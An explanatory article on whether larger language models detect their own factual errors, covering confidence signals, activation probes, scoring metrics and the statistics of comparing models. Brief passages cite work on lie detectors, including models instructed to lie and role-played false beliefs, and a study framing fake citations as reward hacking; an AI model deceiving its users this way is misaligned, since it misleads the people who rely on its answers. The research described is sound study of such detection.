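# Do larger and more capable language models detect factual errors better?

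## What does it mean for a model to detect its own factual errors?

A large language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train it on very large collections of text, and it answers a question by adding one probable token after another. This procedure does not guarantee that the answer is true. The model writes wrong dates, invented references and incorrect sums as fluently as correct ones, so a reader new to the subject cannot tell them apart by style.

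Factuality detection means using a signal taken from the model to tell true content from false. The signal is a number for each statement or answer that should be high when the content is true and low when it is false. Software can use it to hold back doubtful answers, look them up or pass them to a person. Even a model that is wrong half the time may be worth using if the signal identifies the wrong answers. Models have become much larger and more capable since researchers began studying these signals. It is much less clear whether the signals have improved too, partly because studies that seem to address the question often measure different things.

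Some of the vocabulary comes from psychology, where metacognition is a person's ability to monitor and regulate their own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues, in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), found no agreed meaning for the word in research on language models. Error detection can be defined without settling whether a program has anything like self-awareness. Servajean and Servajean, in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), take an openly instrumental view, in which what matters is whether confidence ratings predict correct answers. In that modest sense, a model detects its errors when some signal from it is reliably lower for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

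### Three tasks that look alike

An experimenter can test error detection by writing statements such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and having the model judge whether each is true or false. This method is convenient because the experimenter can write thousands of statements and decide how many are true. But the statements may be quite unlike anything the model would write itself, and a model that rejects the one about Sydney might never have made that error.

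In self-evaluation, a model judges its own output. When it answers "What is the capital of Australia?", the signal has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This may be harder than judging text from another source, because a model's wrong answers are ones to which it gave a fair amount of probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, noted that such answers may lie close to the model's boundary between valid and invalid. They found that models of every size sorted smaller models' answers more easily than their own.

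A model may judge the same words differently depending on whether they are presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by moving an answer from the assistant's message to the user's message, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and its title states the result. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted errors in both places and counted how often models corrected them. Many models corrected an error that came from outside but not the same error in their own output. Across fourteen open models, this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, according to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and appending "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. The experiment measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted, which is harder than giving the right verdict when asked. Still, it suggests that success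 on supplied statements should not be taken as success on a model's own mistakes.

In prediction before answering, a signal is used to forecast from the question alone whether the model's answer will be right. *CALIBER* (2026) writes this as estimating P(c = 1 | x), where x is the question and c = 1 if the answer is correct. Self-evaluation estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), which can also draw on the model's written reasoning z and its answer ŷ. The extra information seems to help a little. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence before and after answering, on 1,800 samples per subject area, and found the later estimates better calibrated and more predictive by a generally modest margin. Some questions are hard for every model, so a signal that tracked general difficulty would predict errors well without containing anything specific to the model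 under study.

### Asking the model

The standard way of asking comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who called the resulting number P(True). Once the model has produced an answer, a second prompt presents the question and the answer together:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The experimenter does not simply read off the letter that comes next. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the probabilities of the two letters carry more information than the choice between them. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, write the calculation as

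P(True) = exp(log p(A)) / (exp(log p(A)) + exp(log p(B))).

The formula uses logarithms because software usually returns log-probabilities. Since exp(log p) = p, it simplifies to p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Suppose the model gives 0.12 to "A", 0.48 to "B" and the remaining 0.40 to other tokens, such as the word "false" written out. Then P(True) is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20. Because the formula ignores the probability given to other tokens, P(True) can look decisive (0.9, say) even when the model gave hardly any probability to either letter.

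P(True) requires token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) gives this as one reason for settling for plain yes-or-no replies. Another is that models now often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. That reasoning largely determines the answer letter, so the letter's probability no longer reflects the model's earlier uncertainty. Recovering that uncertainty would require sampling many responses to the same question.

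The alternative is to have the model state its confidence in its reply. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the model gives a figure from 0 to 100%, either before or after solving the problem. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. This method works with any model that accepts text, but the stated figure is itself generated text, so a written "90%" need not match the model's internal probabilities. Stated confidence is also coarse. Cacioli, in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), cites a finding that more than 78% of replies on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers, which leaves most answers tied with many others. However, Kapikiran and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their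 token probabilities. Because the two measures can differ, a study that uses only one has not tested the other.

Averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a signal that takes less compute, since it doesn't require asking the model anything further. The assumption is that an answer the model produced with high probability is more likely to be right. Cacioli uses this average but acknowledges that it measures fluency, and an answer that repeats a common misconception can be very fluent.

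### Reading the activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one vector per token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. The next layer computes each token's new vector from its old one and those of the tokens before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Researchers copy that vector, called x, at a chosen layer.

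A linear probe turns x into a probability:

σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x. The product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. We can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it. To find w and b, researchers collect vectors for many examples labelled true or false and fit the weights so that the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They then test the probe on examples held back from the fitting. For example, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) fits its probes on 90% of a set of multiple-choice questions and tests them on the other 10%. The language model itself does not change during fitting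 or testing.

A probe's task depends on which token it reads. At the end of a supplied statement, it judges the statement, and at the end of the model's own answer, the task is self-evaluation. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses the vector after the question and before the first token of the answer, so its probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly. P(IK), the "I know" probability introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, falls between asking the model and probing it, because they attached a small classifier to the last token but retrained the whole model along with it.

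A successful probe shows that one can predict the label from the activations, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that remains in the activations but that no later layer uses. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) borrows a comparison from neuroscience, that a good enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the retina, yet nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes such experiments on grammatical features.

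A probe can flag likely errors in a deployed system whether or not the model itself uses the information the probe detects. But claiming that the model "knew" its answer was wrong requires stronger evidence, showing that the model does use that information.

A more awkward problem for both is that the probe may have learned something other than truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports the objection that researchers can seldom rule out some other feature that happened to correlate with the label in the training examples. If the true sentences in a set mostly concern famous places, a probe that detects famous places will appear to detect truth. The practical defence is to measure how well the obvious shortcuts predict the label on their own, as *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does. Its probe read the last token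 of a programming task and predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, scoring 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing (the AUROC, defined in the next part). Prompt length alone, with no access to the model, scored 0.657. The researchers therefore also removed the linear effect of length from the activations before fitting the probe.

Probes can also miss information that is present, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. One reason for keeping probes linear is that a very flexible classifier can memorise even random labels, but a linear probe may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. For example, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes scored 0.64 and small neural networks 0.76 on a 20-billion-parameter model set to reason at length.

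### Scoring the signal

Asking and probing both produce a number between 0 and 1 for each item, and researchers commonly use three measures to judge those numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Among all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

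Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores order and asks whether the numbers mean what they say. Sort the answers by confidence and divide them into N bins. In each bin i, compare the mean confidence xᵢ with the fraction correct yᵢ, and average the gaps:

ECE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|.

Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equally many predictions in each.

The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared distance between confidence pᵢ and outcome cᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean now runs over the N answers:

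Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)².

Lower is better. Always giving 0.5 yields 0.25.

Suppose two invented models, S and L, each answer ten questions.

| | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in correct answers | .9 .8 .7 .6 .4 | .95 .95 .9 .9 .9 .85 .8 .8 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | .5 .3 .3 .2 .1 | .9 .85 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 48% | 88% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.56 |
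| Brier score | 0.114 | 0.167 |

For S there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in all but one, where it is at .4 and the wrong answer is at .5, so the AUROC is 24/25 = 0.96. For L there are 8 × 2 = 16 pairs, and ties count as half. Two correct answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at .9 and three tie with it, for a score of 3.5. Five have higher confidence than the wrong answer at .85 and one ties with it, for a score of 5.5. The total is 9 out of 16, or 0.56, so L detects its errors less well than S even though it answers more questions correctly. If a user accepted only the six most confident answers from each model, five of the six would be correct in both cases. Compared with accepting every answer, this raises accuracy from 50% to 83% for S but only from 80% to 83% for L.

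Real models can also be more accurate but worse at detecting their own errors. Kapikiran and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. GPT-4.1 answered 55.8% correctly and Ministral 34.9%, but the AUROC of P(True) was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.67 for Ministral. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC, at 0.71 compared with 0.57 for Ministral.

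Calibration does not measure discrimination. Cacioli describes a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, a model that reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its confidence figures would badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities of being correct.

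The Brier score can also mislead because it depends partly on accuracy. Fleming and Lau give its standard decomposition, O + C − R, in *How to measure metacognition* (2014). If a is accuracy, O is a(1 − a), which depends only on how often the answers are right. C is the calibration gap, and R is the resolution, which grows as correct and wrong answers fall into different confidence levels. Cacioli's constant 90% confidence has C = R = 0 and a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. That beats the 0.114 of model S, whose confidence separates right from wrong almost perfectly. Very low accuracy can also produce a good score. Kadavath and colleagues note that their small models could trivially get a good Brier score on a programming test because nearly all their programs were wrong.

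All of these measures also depend on how answers are graded, and grading errors can produce a spurious finding. Cacioli initially reported that, among four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00. But the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed to detect correct answers inside longer sentences. With corrected grades, the correlation weakened to −0.80 on one set of questions and to zero on the other.

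### Separating self-assessment from skill

Even with perfect grading, AUROC does not isolate the ability to assess oneself. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses at random in a two-choice task. The person is right half the time, but only by chance, so introspection cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The evidence that produces an answer is also the evidence available for judging it, so AUROC tends to rise as the evidence improves, even if the person makes no better use of it.

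Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory. Suppose the task is to label sentences as positive or negative in tone. The hit rate (HR) is the share of positive sentences labelled positive, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of negative sentences labelled positive. Skill at the task is

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ works backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, one who wasted no evidence, would need in order to produce the ratings actually seen. Both are in the same units, so one can divide them. The M-ratio, meta-d′/d′, is 1 when confidence uses all the evidence behind the answers; at 0.7, Fleming and Lau explain, 30% of it gets lost on the way to the confidence judgement.

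Servajean and Servajean measured AUROC and M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination of model and task. AUROC closely followed task skill, measured by d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The M-ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. In one comparison, Mistral had a lower AUROC but a higher M-ratio on one task than DeepSeek had on another.

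The correction is imperfect. Rahnev, in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), tested 17 measures on data from human volunteers, found that many depend strongly on task performance, and concluded that no measure has every desirable property. *Measuring metacognitive performance* finds that the M-ratio still depends on skill, though weakly, and that it varies a good deal when the same people are tested again.

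A more basic problem is that meta-d′ assumes a choice between two alternatives, which a factual question like "What is the capital of Australia?" does not offer. Researchers can relabel answers as correct or incorrect and calculate it that way, but Cacioli shows that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of counts, so their ratio is near 1 whatever the model does. He instead divides the mutual information between correctness and confidence by the entropy of correctness. The result is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the confidence. This measure adjusts for the share of correct answers, but not for how much evidence the model had, which was the purpose of dividing by d′.

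So AUROC remains the usual metric for open questions. A higher AUROC in a stronger model helps users tell which answers to trust, whatever caused the increase. But it is weak evidence that self-assessment improved as a separate ability, because greater skill at the task could have caused the increase.

### Larger and more capable

Scale is the size of a model, normally measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Capability is how well the model performs. The two tend to rise together within a model family, a set of models in several sizes that one developer trained in a similar way, but models of the same size can differ in which questions they can answer. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and the same 12 billion parameters. They trained one on four passes through a high-quality collection of text, and the other on a single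 pass mixed with lower-quality web pages. On a trivia test, the first correctly answered 650 questions that the second got wrong, and the second correctly answered 826 that the first got wrong.

The table gives the accuracies of S and L but not their sizes. L could have ten times as many parameters as S, or it could be S after better training, and the AUROCs would be the same. Comparing models of different sizes within one family comes closest to isolating the effect of scale. When a study compares a small model from one developer with a large model from another, the training data and methods also differ, so any of these could explain a difference in error detection.

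## What did probes of small models find?

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on the activations of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, two Meta models with about 7 billion parameters each. They reasoned that predicting the text after a statement requires information about whether the statement is true. For example, a text will often correct the misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth", but may move on to other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun". The activations at the end of a sentence should therefore depend on whether the sentence is true.

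This could hold even for a false sentence that the model has just written, because a model fixes each token before it computes the next. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible beginning, but few true sentences start that way. Azaria and Mitchell had GPT-4 complete it, and GPT-4 added "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. A signal that appears only at the end of the sentence comes too late to prevent such an error.

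### True and false sentences from templates

Azaria and Mitchell needed sentences that were plainly true or false and covered unrelated topics. They filled templates from tables of cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. True sentences used the values in a single row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false sentence, they substituted a value from another row, chosen at random, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. The resulting True-False dataset has 6,084 sentences, about half of them true.

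Their probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It takes the 4,096 activations of the sentence's last token at one layer of the language model and passes them through three layers of its own, with 256, 128 and 64 units. Each of these units adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. A final unit turns the result into a probability that the sentence is true.

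Such a network has over a million weights, and each training set had only about 5,000 sentences, so the probe might have memorised them. To test this, Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for every topic. Memorising which city lies in which country would not help a probe judge sentences about chemical elements. They also shuffled the true and false labels at random, and accuracy on the training sentences fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. This suggests that the probe had been relying on real structure in the activations.

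For Llama 2, the best average accuracy on the held-out topics was 0.83, at layer 16 of 32. For OPT it was 0.71, at layer 20. Accuracy varied a good deal by topic. At its best layer, Llama 2 reached 0.92 on cities but only 0.69 on elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjectured that the models' training data contained more information about cities and companies than about elements and animals.

They also asked OPT to judge the sentences using few-shot prompting, which puts a few labelled examples (here three or five) before the sentence to be judged. Accuracy was about 0.54, hardly better than guessing. They ran this baseline only on OPT, so the fair comparison is with OPT's 0.71, not Llama 2's 0.83. The same classifier also scored 0.54 when trained on the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model, which makes it less likely that something in the wording of the sentences gave the answers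 away.

### False statements that the model finds plausible

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the same sentences, with twenty probes for each layer, and got the same best averages to two decimal places. They objected that random substitution produces statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would be very unlikely to write.

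They measured plausibility by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

PP = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones. Text that the model finds likely has low perplexity. For each true statement, they put every alternative value from the table into the template and computed the perplexity of each version. If the true version was not among the lowest tenth, they took this as a sign that the model lacked the fact and dropped it. Otherwise, they considered only false versions with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, and drew from these at random, favouring the most plausible. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the original false symbol was Cs and the new one, for Llama 2, was Tm.

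About 1,600 statements per model remained, covering the five topics that came from tables. Llama 2's best average was 0.77, from probes trained on the new kind of statement, while probes trained on the original sentences reached 0.74. OPT's best average was 0.65. The loss varied by topic. Llama 2 still scored 0.93 on cities but fell from 0.79 to 0.63 on animals, though the 0.63 could easily be several points off because there were only 116 animal statements.

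The result is fairly favourable to Azaria and Mitchell. In the new set, false statements often had lower perplexity than true ones, so a probe that measured only how likely a sentence was would have done badly. The activations seem to contain information about truth beyond a sentence's likelihood.

### Answers the models wrote themselves

Azaria and Mitchell's probes had limited success detecting a model's own errors. They gave OPT true statements, had it write a sentence to follow each, and kept 245 that made factual claims. Three people checked whether these were true. Probes trained on the template sentences reached an accuracy of at most 0.64 on the generated ones, although the AUROC was 0.76. The probes ranked the sentences better than they classified them, because they called about 70% of them true when fewer than half were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy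 to 0.71.

Servedio and colleagues built a much larger test from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with reference answers:

1. They gave the model each question ten times and sampled an answer each time, so that the answers could differ.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct or incorrect.
3. They computed p, the fraction of correct answers to each question, and kept the question only if |p − 0.5| < 0.1.

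A question with all ten answers remaining would pass only if they were evenly split, since four or six correct answers fall exactly on the boundary. The researchers also removed very short and duplicate answers, which allowed other fractions, such as the four correct and three incorrect answers in a published example about Guinevere's husband. The rule left roughly 5,000 answers for each model. The questions came from fourteen quiz websites. The researchers trained new probes on answers from thirteen of them and tested the probes on the fourteenth.

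Average accuracy was between 0.555 and 0.594 across both models and all five layers. These probes had trained on model-written answers, so unfamiliar material cannot fully explain the low accuracy. Adjusting the cut-off did not help, although it had helped with the 245 sentences from OPT. Similar tests on TruthfulQA and on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, gave results near 0.5.

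The table compares the best layer's average accuracy on each kind of material. True and false items are roughly balanced throughout, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Material | Llama 2-7b | OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences, random false values | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Template sentences, plausible false values | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Sentences OPT wrote after a true statement | not tested | 0.64 |
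| Sampled answers to TriviaQA questions | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Llama 2 leads by 12 points on the original sentences but by only about one point on the TriviaQA answers. Comparing models on template sentences may therefore be a poor way to predict how they compare on their own errors.

Individual predictions suggest that these probes were fragile. One probe gave "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a probability of 0.79, but gave the false version with cow's milk 0.85. When Llama 2 phrased the correct answer as "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'", the probability fell to 0.49.

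### What the selection rule leaves out

Servedio and colleagues assume that activations can carry information about an answer's truth only if the model has some knowledge of the fact. When a model's answers to a question are mostly wrong, they take this as a sign that the knowledge is missing or partial, while mostly right answers suggest that the model has the knowledge and rarely errs. So they keep the questions in between, which the model can answer correctly but often doesn't.

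This excludes errors the model makes every time. If it answers "Sydney" in all ten samples when asked for the capital of Australia, the question drops out. Asking again doesn't expose these errors, so a working probe would be most useful for them, but the TriviaQA result doesn't show how well probes catch them.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled thirty answers to each TriviaQA question from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted the questions by the pattern of answers and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activations. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time. These scores measure how well a probe recognises the pattern, not how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. Still,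 consistent errors seem harder to recognise from the activations than scattered guesses.

The rule also makes the test hard by removing question difficulty as a clue, which most tests allow. Suppose half the questions are easy for a model and half are hard, and it answers 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. A probe that recognised easy questions could call every answer to them true and every other answer false, and it would be right 90% of the time without using the answers. On questions that the model gets right half the time, the same probe would be right 50% of the time.

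Real probes seem to benefit from this clue about difficulty. Orgad and colleagues fitted a probe to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and it scored an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.77 for Llama3-8b-instruct. Such a probe gives every answer to a question the same score, so it would be almost useless on the questions Servedio and colleagues kept. Their test is still a fair measure of the ability to judge a particular answer, but a user who wants a warning would also want the clue about difficulty. The 0.59 probably underestimates how well a probe would perform on ordinary questions, where it could use that clue.

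Label errors may also have contributed to the drop but are unlikely to explain all of it. Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough human checking would have been desirable. But if GPT-4o mini had mislabelled 10% of answers at random, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.83 would still have scored 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.76.

The choice of token may matter more. SAPLMA reads the last token, but Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the "exact answer" tokens, the part of a reply that determines whether it is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Moving the probe from the last token to these tokens raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral and from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama 3. P(True) scored 0.66 and 0.73 on the same models, respectively. These figures are not directly comparable with the accuracies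 from Servedio and colleagues, because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off and the questions were not restricted to even splits.

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose one of thirty answers sampled from Mistral for each question. Accuracy rose substantially, even where a right and a wrong answer had come up about equally often, which is nearly the condition that Servedio and colleagues imposed. Choosing one answer from thirty is easier than labelling every answer, because the probe only has to rank one correct answer first. The two studies also used different models and probed different tokens. Neither result settles whether activations can separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

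### Transfer between tasks

A probe that works well on one set of questions may fail on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews, and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal for truth because they counted a reversed signal as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. The probes seldom did better than a simple measure that needs no training, the lowest score the model gave to any token of its exact answer. The exceptions were mostly probes trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode truth in several ways, each tied to a kind of task.

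*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports probes that fail to transfer between kinds of falsehood, with a similar pattern in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so failed transfer doesn't prove that no general signal exists.

Later results are mixed. *DRIFT* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a detector on one of four datasets at a time, then tested it on the others. Most scores were between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector had both question and answer, and mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 when it had only the question, so much of what transferred may again have been the ability to recognize hard questions. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), by contrast, a general truthfulness probe scored 0.434, worse than guessing, at telling invented citations from real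 ones in an 8-billion-parameter model's own writing. The probe read activations from a compressed copy of the model, which may have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

### Do the probes track truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave a more basic reason for doubt in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters, and it again did well on held-out topics, with an average accuracy of up to 0.83. They then tested the probes on negated sentences from two topics. A probe that detects truth should accept "The earth orbits the sun" and reject "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", but five of six probes did worse than chance on the negated sentences, with the lowest accuracy at 0.37. This is what one would expect of a probe that registered whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together and largely ignored the negation.

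More varied training helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences from one topic to the training set, along with the un-negated versions of the test sentences. Accuracy rose to at most 0.60 on scientific facts and 0.63 on companies.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method proposed by Burns and colleagues in 2022 that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe gives them, training minimises the average of

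(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. A probe that tracks truth would meet both conditions, but so would one that follows the rule "sentences without 'not' are true". In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned roughly that rule. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and this method cannot score below 50%.

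Later work has narrowed the objection about negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified negated ones almost exactly backwards in early layers but did well on them in middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, so their probes might have done better in the middle layers.

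Their other argument applies to any layer. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, and the true ones also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify and present in textbooks. On such data, a probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would score just as well as one that detected truth. Removing the overlap entirely would require sentences that researchers cannot label reliably. The difference would matter most for popular misconceptions, which are widely believed but false.

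A related test separates truth from what a character would believe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when true and false answers came from the same character. A probe can therefore be useful on material like its training data even if it hasn't isolated truth.

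These experiments don't show whether larger models would do better. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes still failed on negation in LLaMA 30b, which is several times larger than the models Azaria and Mitchell used, but they ran no smaller model for comparison. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that detectors of lies told on instruction improved with model capability across 31 models, though such lies are not the same as mistakes. Servedio and colleagues studied mistakes in models' own answers, but their two models were nearly equal in size, so their results cannot show a trend with size. They list this as a limitation and write that larger or more complex models might do better, particularly at self-evaluation.

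## Why can a few small models not show a trend with size?

Repeating the experiments of Servedio and colleagues with a larger model to see whether its probes score higher would tell us very little about how error detection changes with size. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of items, models differ in many respects besides size, and some common choices of measure and method can create or hide a trend.

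### Few models

Suppose size has no effect on error detection. Three models will still get different scores, if only because their training differed. The scores can fall in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, all equally likely, and in one of these they rise from the smallest model to the largest. Chance therefore produces a perfect trend one time in 6. With n models the probability is 1/n!, which is 1 in 24 for four models and 1 in 720 for six.

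The real chance of a lucky ordering is usually higher. A researcher who would also have reported a steady fall has to count both orders, which doubles the chance to 1 in 3 for three models and 1 in 12 for four. Since 1 in 12 is about 8%, four models in perfect order don't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Trying several tests raises the chance further. Over ten unrelated tests, the chance that three models score in rising order at least once is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%.

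Adding datasets doesn't make up for having few models. If the same three models rank in order of size on all ten datasets, luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. But the largest model may have had better training data, and then it would lead on every dataset for a reason unrelated to its size.

### Few items

An AUROC is an estimate, and a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of this variation. The usual formula dates from 1982 and comes from Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*:

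SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of correct items and n₀ the number of wrong ones. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two randomly chosen correct items both rank above the same wrong item, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one randomly chosen correct item ranks above two wrong ones. The formula includes these terms because pairs that share an item are not independent. For example, one wrong item with higher confidence than every correct item puts all of its pairs in the wrong order.

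Take a test with 42 correct and 42 wrong items and an AUROC of 0.80. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64, so

SE² = [0.16 + 41 × 0.027 + 41 × 0.071] / 1,764 ≈ 0.0024,

and the standard error is about 0.05. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.70 to 0.90. If two models each take a separate test of this size, the gap between them has a standard error of √(0.049² + 0.049²) = 0.069, so it has to reach about 0.13 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A gap of 0.05 means little. A reversed order means little too: if the larger model's true AUROC were 0.85 and the smaller one's 0.80, the smaller one would still come out ahead more than one time in five.

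Precision improves slowly with the number of items. Even with 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.014, and a gap between two models has to reach about 0.04 to be distinguishable from noise. Error detection also becomes harder to measure on a fixed test as models improve, because they make fewer errors. A model that answers 95% of the same 1,000 questions correctly leaves only 50 errors to detect, which raises the standard error to 0.025.

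The formula seems reliable enough for this purpose. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a more elaborate estimate, calculated from the individual scores, on forty chemical-screening problems. The two agreed closely, and the largest disagreements came where one class had only eight or sixteen items. However, the formula assumes that items are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* gives a medical example in which several lesions come from one patient, so the formula may understate the uncertainty. Several questions about the same film would have the same effect.

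Testing every model on the same items reduces the error, because an unusually hard set of items lowers all the scores together. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) sets out the correction. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs, the variance of the gap is

SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂.

In the example with 84 items, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error of the gap from 0.069 to 0.049.

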